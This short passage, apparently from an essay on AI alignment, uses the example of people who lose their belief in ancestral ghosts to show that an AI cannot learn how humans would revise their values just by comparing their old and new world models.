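A goal is even harder to carry over when it refers to something that doesn't exist, like the ghosts in Wentworth's example. The follow-up essay describes people who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values and drop the explanation. They could instead drop every value that depended on ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing. Or they could try to work out which values they would have had anyway.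 Their choice doesn't change either world model, so an AI couldn't find the right answer just by comparing the old model with the new one. It would also need to know how these people think they ought to change their minds, and they may not have worked that out yet.
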